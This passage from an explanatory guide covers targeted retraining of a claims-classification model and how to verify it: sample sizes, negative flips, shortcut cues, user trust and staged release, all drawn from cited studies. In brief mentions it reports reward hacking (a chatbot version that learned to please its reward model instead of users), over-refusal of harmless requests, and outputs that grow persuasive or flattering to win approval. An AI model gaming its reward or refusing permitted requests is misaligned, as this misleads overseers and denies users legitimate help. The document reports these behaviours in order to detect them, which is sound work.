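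The developers mixed these corrections with common tasks, rarer requests, and examples of planning and memory. The first stage of training used about 1.2 million steps from 120,000 runs, along with 4.4 million examples for reading screens. They then trained the model with two stages of reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards.

The finished agent completed 72.0% of 100 tasks on real phones, in a benchmark the team built, and 78.9% of tasks on the public AndroidWorld benchmark. The best open model the team compared it with scored 33% and 70.7%, although another open model reached 77.6% on AndroidWorld. The report doesn't compare the agent with one trained without the corrections, so it's unclear how much they contributed. The agent was weakest on tasks that required it to respect safety limits or recognize an impossible request, completing 43.8% of them. Several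 of those tasks test the kind of judgment that the corrections were supposed to improve.

### Comparisons at the same budget

The clearest test of targeting gives two copies of a model the same amount of new data, one chosen for its weaknesses and the other not. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, ran such a test with synthetic data. Their method begins with a benchmark on which the model's right and wrong answers are known:

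1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires.
2. A program groups similar skills, then divides each group into smaller ones, which produces a tree. A language model names each branch.
3. The program tests whether accuracy on each branch is significantly below a threshold, in this case 40%. It looks inside weak branches so that it doesn't blame all of algebra for a failure in one part of it.

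This identified nine weaknesses in mathematics and five in data-science programming. For each subject, another language model wrote 128 questions aimed at the weaknesses and answered them. The comparison models received the same number of questions, written from a general description of the subject or from weaknesses that other methods had found.

Training on the targeted questions raised accuracy on the mathematics test from 48.7% to 52.4%, about two and a half times the gain from general questions. On the programming test, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.9%, which was also more than with any other description. These are averages over five training runs, with standard errors of about 0.3 points. When the tree was built with a different way of grouping the skills, the programming result was only 33.4%, almost halving the gain. The method also started from known answers, which a team that relies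 on reviewers doesn't have.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SURE-Tagger*, compared ways of choosing real recordings to train a speech recognition model. They labeled each recording with attributes such as the number of speakers, overlapping speech and background noise. They grouped a set of test recordings by these attributes and measured the model's errors in each group. They then chose one hour of training audio from a separate pool, favoring the kinds of recording with the most errors. Training on this hour cut the model's error rate by 14.3% in relative terms. Training on an hour of random audio, or on an hour chosen with the help of written captions, raised the error rate above its level before training.

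Targeted selection doesn't always beat random selection. Chatterjee and colleagues compared random selection with a rule that favored rare classes, using Slovenian articles in which only about 1% of the portrayals were negative. They enlarged the training set in steps and scored each model by its F1 averaged equally over the three classes. Favoring rare classes was ahead by 6.3 points with 1% of the data and by 7.5 points with 5%. Random selection was ahead by 5.2 points with 2%, and at every size from 10% to 40%. Models trained on the same complete Slovenian data still differed by up to 3.3 points, so chance may explain part of these reversals. The rule also had an unrealistic advantage, because it chose examples using labels that a real team wouldn't have yet.

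Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs some examples of a rare class early on, but that continuing to favor it delays the broader mix that random selection provides. The insurer's 54,000 examples of other claims already provide that mix. Chatterjee and colleagues' rule also favored classes for being rare, whether or not the model did badly on them, whereas Zeng and colleagues and Peng and colleagues based theirs on measured errors. The warning against continuing to favor rare classes is therefore stronger for a team building its first training set than for one adding to an existing set.

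The insurer can run its own comparison before spending the whole budget. It would train one copy of the model with 200 additional new-policy claims and another with 200 additional claims drawn from all traffic, then test both on the same fresh claims. Under the assumed curves, the targeted copy would make about 73 fewer errors a month than the current model, and the other copy about 6 fewer. If the two copies do about equally well, the team should go back to diagnosing the cause before buying the other 800 labels.

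## Checking that retraining worked and broke nothing else

If the assumed learning curve is right, 1,000 more labels will remove about 153 of the 300 monthly errors on the new policy type. The team checks this by testing the retrained model on held-out claims of that type, then tests it on held-out claims of every other kind to check that nothing else got worse. If the model passes both tests, the team tries it on live claims and then releases it in stages.

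### How many claims each test needs

The team keeps the holdout set out of both the search for slices and the retraining. For the new policy type, it draws claims at random from all those that fit the description. An expert categorizes each claim without seeing either model's output.

The number of claims depends on the size of the change the team wants to detect. If the old and new models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the team tests each on its own random sample, each sample needs

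n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is its chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall from 30% to 15%,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.0225 = 118

The table compares this with two possible regressions, meaning slices the retrained model handles worse than the old one did. The last column is for a team that counts its usual reviewers' overrides, with the sensitivity and false override rate assumed earlier.

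| Change in error rate | Errors a month | Claims per version, expert answers | Claims per version, overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy type, 30% to 15% | −150 | 118 | 212 |
| Handwritten, 8% to 10% | +40 | 3,200 | 6,300 |
| Ordinary, 2% to 3% | +170 | 3,800 | 12,100 |

The rise in the error rate on ordinary claims would add 170 errors a month, more than the 153 that retraining removes, but detecting it takes 32 times as many claims. With 1,000 claims per version, the team would miss the rise about 70% of the time.

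An expert would need about 190 hours to review 3,800 claims at three minutes each. Running the old and new models on the same claims avoids most of that work, because the expert needs to read only the claims on which they disagree. When both choose the same category, both are right or both are wrong, so the claim doesn't affect the difference in their error rates. Suppose the new model gets 1.5% of ordinary claims newly wrong and 0.5% newly right, which raises its error rate from 2% to 3%. A sample of about 1,570 claims would have an 80% chance of revealing the rise. The expert would read about 31 of them, plus any that both models get wrong in different ways, without knowing which model chose which category.

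Finding no significant rise doesn't prove that there was none. Suppose both versions run on 4,000 ordinary claims, and each gets 32 right that the other gets wrong. The estimated change is zero, with a margin of

1.96 × √(32 + 32) / 4,000 = 0.4 percentage points

The team can therefore rule out a rise of more than about 67 errors a month. It should decide before the test how large a rise it would accept.

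Poor labels in the holdout set can hide a real improvement. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which of two chatbot replies people would find more engaging. When they tested it against one annotator's choice for each pair, accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. Those pairs were probably easier, but a team with only the first test would have concluded that the training had failed.

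Reusing a holdout set makes its results too favorable. Suppose ten retrained versions all have a true error rate of 30% and make their mistakes on different claims. On 118 claims, the best of the ten would typically show an error rate of about 23.5%. The team should choose among versions on a separate set, use the holdout set only for the chosen one, and replace it with fresh claims for the next round.

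### New errors behind a better average

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues measured negative flips in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). When they doubled the training data, the error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but 4.0% of all test images went from right to wrong. The new model must therefore have corrected about 8.9% of the images.

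Some flips come from chance in training. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights had the same accuracy, 78.3%, but gave different predictions for 10.4% of the images. Starting from the old model's weights didn't prevent flips. The claims team could retrain once on its old data alone and count the flips to estimate how many would happen without the new examples.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found flips in language models too. Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. But it missed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Those 365 are 12% of all 3,000 questions, the measure that Yan and colleagues use. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, only 31 of 1,196 right answers became wrong.

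The high figure on MMLU-Pro may partly reflect lucky guesses, because the models had to answer without reasoning first and Qwen2.5 was right on fewer than half of the questions. Moving to a new model generation also changes more than targeted retraining does, so the insurer's share of flips should be smaller.

Checking only cases where the old model was unsure would miss some flipped answers. In the same update, the old model was less confident in a flipped MMLU-Pro answer than in a preserved one 81% of the time. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, that figure was 45%, no better than chance, though it is based on only 15 flips.

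The team should list the negative flips and search them for slices, as it did with the overrides. It should weigh scattered flips against the corrections, but if many flips share a describable property, retraining may have created a new blind spot.

Training can also discourage flips. Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which adds a penalty for moving away from the old model's outputs:

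ordinary loss + λ × Σ (α + β × [1 if the old model was right on example i, otherwise 0]) × distanceᵢ

Here distanceᵢ measures how far the new model's output on example i is from the old model's. They set α to 1 and β to 5, so the penalty was six times as strong where the old model had been right. When they trained the same kind of network twice on the same data, the penalty reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. In the test with doubled data, it reduced them from 4.0% to 2.9% but raised the new model's error rate from 23.7% to 24.8%. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that began with a fixed limit on the negative flip rate, possibly zero, but then relaxed it into a distillation term during training.

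If the retrained model is one component of a larger system, the team should also count flips in the system's final output. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines the effect of replacing the search component in a question-answering system. For questions where the new search no longer found the relevant passages, only 15–21% of the final answers went from right to wrong. Most of the others were already wrong. Of the 79 answers that had been right across three search models, 76 became wrong when the passages were lost.

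### Correcting one shortcut and strengthening another

A model may rely on several misleading cues at once. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) argue that training against one cue can increase reliance on the others. They built UrbanCars, an image set for training and testing models to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, 95% of the cars of each type had a matching background, such as an alley for a city car, and 95% had a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. In 0.25% of the images, neither matched. They measured how far accuracy fell when the background was unusual, when the object was unusual, and when both were. Testing only the background would not show whether a retrained model had come to rely more on the object.

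"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" tests many correction methods, including group DRO and Just Train Twice, and reports that many reduced reliance on one cue while increasing it on another. It also describes an unplanned example in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to test photographs of cartons raised an ordinary network's accuracy on them by 40 percentage points. The increase was 52 points for a network trained on restyled images, which should make it rely less on texture.

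This one comparison isn't conclusive. Across all kinds of photographs, the watermark lowered the restyled network's accuracy by 17.3 points and the ordinary network's by 26.7, so by that measure the restyled network relied on it less.

The insurer could get a similar result within the new policy type. Suppose, as before, that the old model labels 500 of these claims "water damage" each month, that 300 of them are really floods, and that these are its only errors. A retrained model might learn to treat the policy's name as a sign of flood. If it gets 270 of the 300 floods right but mislabels 120 of the 200 real water damage claims, it makes 150 errors instead of 300. The error rate falls from 30% to 15%, as the team hoped, but most customers with water damage now get the wrong category. The holdout set should include enough claims to check floods and water damage separately, under both the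 new policy and the old ones.

Language models need similar paired tests. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between a model abandoning a right answer because the user objects and correcting a wrong one because the user supplies evidence. A developer who trains against the first behavior should also check that the model still does the second.

### Users who have learned when to trust the model

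An update that reduces a model's errors can still worsen the decisions people make with it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose model predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to the hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

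In one experiment, online workers judged whether boxes were defective, with advice from a model that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they declined it. Always accepting would break even on average, so to make money they had to learn which boxes the model got wrong, for example blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, the model's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers earned more than with no update if the model now failed only on some of the same boxes, but less if it failed on new kinds.

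Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. When they trained simple models on 5,000 examples instead of 200, every new model was better overall, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. A model trained on only 200 examples is right by luck fairly often, so an established claims model should lose fewer of its right answers when retrained. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 gets right 71% of the questions that Qwen2.5 got right.

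They proposed adding extra loss for errors on examples that the old model got right, and found that this could often improve compatibility with little loss of performance. Yan and colleagues tried essentially the same penalty on larger image networks. It reduced negative flips only from 6.4% to 5.7% on one dataset and raised them from 7.8% to 11.1% on another. The insurer would have to test the penalty on its own model before relying on it.

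Claims reviewers develop habits like the doctor's. If they have learned to read new-policy claims closely and pass ordinary ones quickly, they will probably miss new errors the model makes on ordinary claims. The team should tell them which kinds of claim the retrained model handles better and which it handles worse.

### Live trials and staged release

Live use can reveal faults that testing on a holdout set misses, such as the software error that fed zeros into the child-welfare model. The safest first step is to run both the old and new models on live claims, use only the old model's answers, and compare the two sets. This reveals missing inputs and unexpected disagreements, but not how reviewers respond to the new model's answers.

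The team randomly assigns some claims to the new model, perhaps 10% at first, then 50%, then all. If ordinary errors rise from 2% to 3%, the first stage adds 17 errors a month, compared with 170 if the new model handled every claim. With a small stage, the team can reliably detect only large faults. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% takes about 134 claims per version, while detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes thousands. The team should set the conditions for going back to the old model in advance and keep that model ready to run.

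The team should also decide in advance when it will look at the results. If it tests five times during a trial and stops at the first difference that is significant at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

Nie and colleagues developed language models at Meta for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and tested them in a long series of live trials. They produced 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Each trial lasted seven days and typically gave the new and old versions 10% of the traffic each. The researchers measured breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much active users engaged with them). They report that seven of the eight post-launch versions improved on the one before.

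| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

V12 was the exception, although it had done very well on one test before release. A reward model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, rated V12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations. Successful versions usually scored 50–65%. On internal conversations, V12 scored only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 had learned to score well on the reward model instead of satisfying users. They now treat scores above 65% as a warning, although that limit is based largely on one failure.

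Other qualities rose and fell across the series. Refusals of harmless internal requests peaked above 30% in V5 and V6 and settled around 20% by V15. Emoji use jumped in V11 and V12, then fell. People made the corrections, for example by changing the annotation guidelines after V12, although Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting.

Some losses were larger. V7 scored 50.5% on a set of difficult math problems, down from 68.0% for the Llama model it started from, and 66.6% on a set of programming problems, down from 86.0%. The published scores on these tests stop at V7, so they don't show whether later versions recovered.

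These trials measured engagement, and people may chat longer with a character that is wrong. An insurer's trial has to measure whether the category is right. The insurer could assign half of the 1,000 new-policy claims to each version and have an expert decide the right category for 118 claims from each half, which would take about 12 hours.

### Why a falling override rate can mislead

Suppose the override rate on the new policy type falls from 22.4% to 12.2% after retraining. That is what the team should see if the error rate has halved:

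0.02 + 0.15 × (0.70 − 0.02) = 12.2%

But it would see the same fall if the model had not improved and reviewers' sensitivity had dropped from 70% to 36%:

0.02 + 0.30 × (0.36 − 0.02) = 12.2%

Reviewers who hear that the company has fixed the model may check it less carefully, which is a form of automation bias.

Changing which claims go to reviewers can also lower the override rate. While waiting for the new model, the company might follow the earlier plan and review every new-policy claim, which would raise the override rate across all reviews to about 12%. If it went back to its old allocation of reviews when the new model arrived, the rate would fall to 5.3% even if that model were no better.

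The outputs may also have become more persuasive. If the model writes a reason for each category, training on reviewers' approval can reward convincing reasons as well as right answers. Nie and colleagues found a related bias in users' thumbs-up ratings. Users often rated the final answer but not a clarifying question, so a model trained to predict ratings favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The researchers used the predicted ratings only to help choose training examples, not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

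Three safeguards separate these explanations from a real improvement:

- **An unchanged random audit.** The team keeps the selection probabilities and instructions the same before and after the release, so changes in routing don't affect the comparison. At 2%, the audit yields only 20 new-policy claims a month, so the team should raise the rate for that type before the old model retires and keep it there until the comparison is complete.
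- **Blind review.** The person checking an audited claim doesn't see the model's answer, its reasons or its version, so a persuasive output can't influence the result.
- **Repeated seeded cases.** The team measures reviewers' sensitivity again after the release, using new claims with the same mix of errors so that nobody recognizes them. Thirty seeded errors before and 30 after give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 36%. Detecting a fall to 60% takes about 350 each time. Some of the later errors should come from the new model, including its written reasons, because errors copied from the old model won't reveal whether the new one is more persuasive.

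### What changes for the next round, and when to stop

If retraining works as planned and nothing else changes, 647 errors a month remain. The new policy type's share of errors falls from 37.5% to 23%, and ordinary claims account for more than half. The team has to repeat the search for slices using review decisions on the new model's output, because many of the old overrides correct errors that it no longer makes. The error predictor also needs new data, or it will keep flagging claims that the model now gets right.

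Such predictors can quickly become outdated, as happened with Nie and colleagues' preference models. One trained on data up to September 2024 chose the preferred reply 60.8% of the time in that month's live chats with annotators. On October's chats it scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing. Adding October's data to the training set raised the October score to 64.4%. Other things besides the chatbot also changed between batches, but a claims team should still test its predictor after every release.

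If reviewers accept a wrong category and the team trains on it as correct, the next model will be more likely to repeat the error. The team should therefore keep training on blind expert labels.

Another round of retraining is worthwhile only if it removes enough errors to justify its cost. The earlier learning curve suggests that a second 1,000 new-policy labels would remove about 32 errors a month. At $100 per error and an additional cost of $30,000, the priority score would be 0.11. Better text recognition on handwritten claims scores 0.80, so the team should work on that next.

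The second improvement would also be hard to confirm. It would lower the error rate from about 14.7% to 11.5%, and detecting that with separate samples would take about 1,800 claims per version, or nearly four months of new-policy claims in total. Running both versions on the same claims would take fewer claims, but a team that can't collect enough claims to check an improvement has little reason to make it.

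The team should stop sooner if new errors elsewhere cancel the gains, or if experts disagree about most of the remaining errors. The random audit continues either way, because the next new policy will bring claims that neither the model nor its reviewers have seen.
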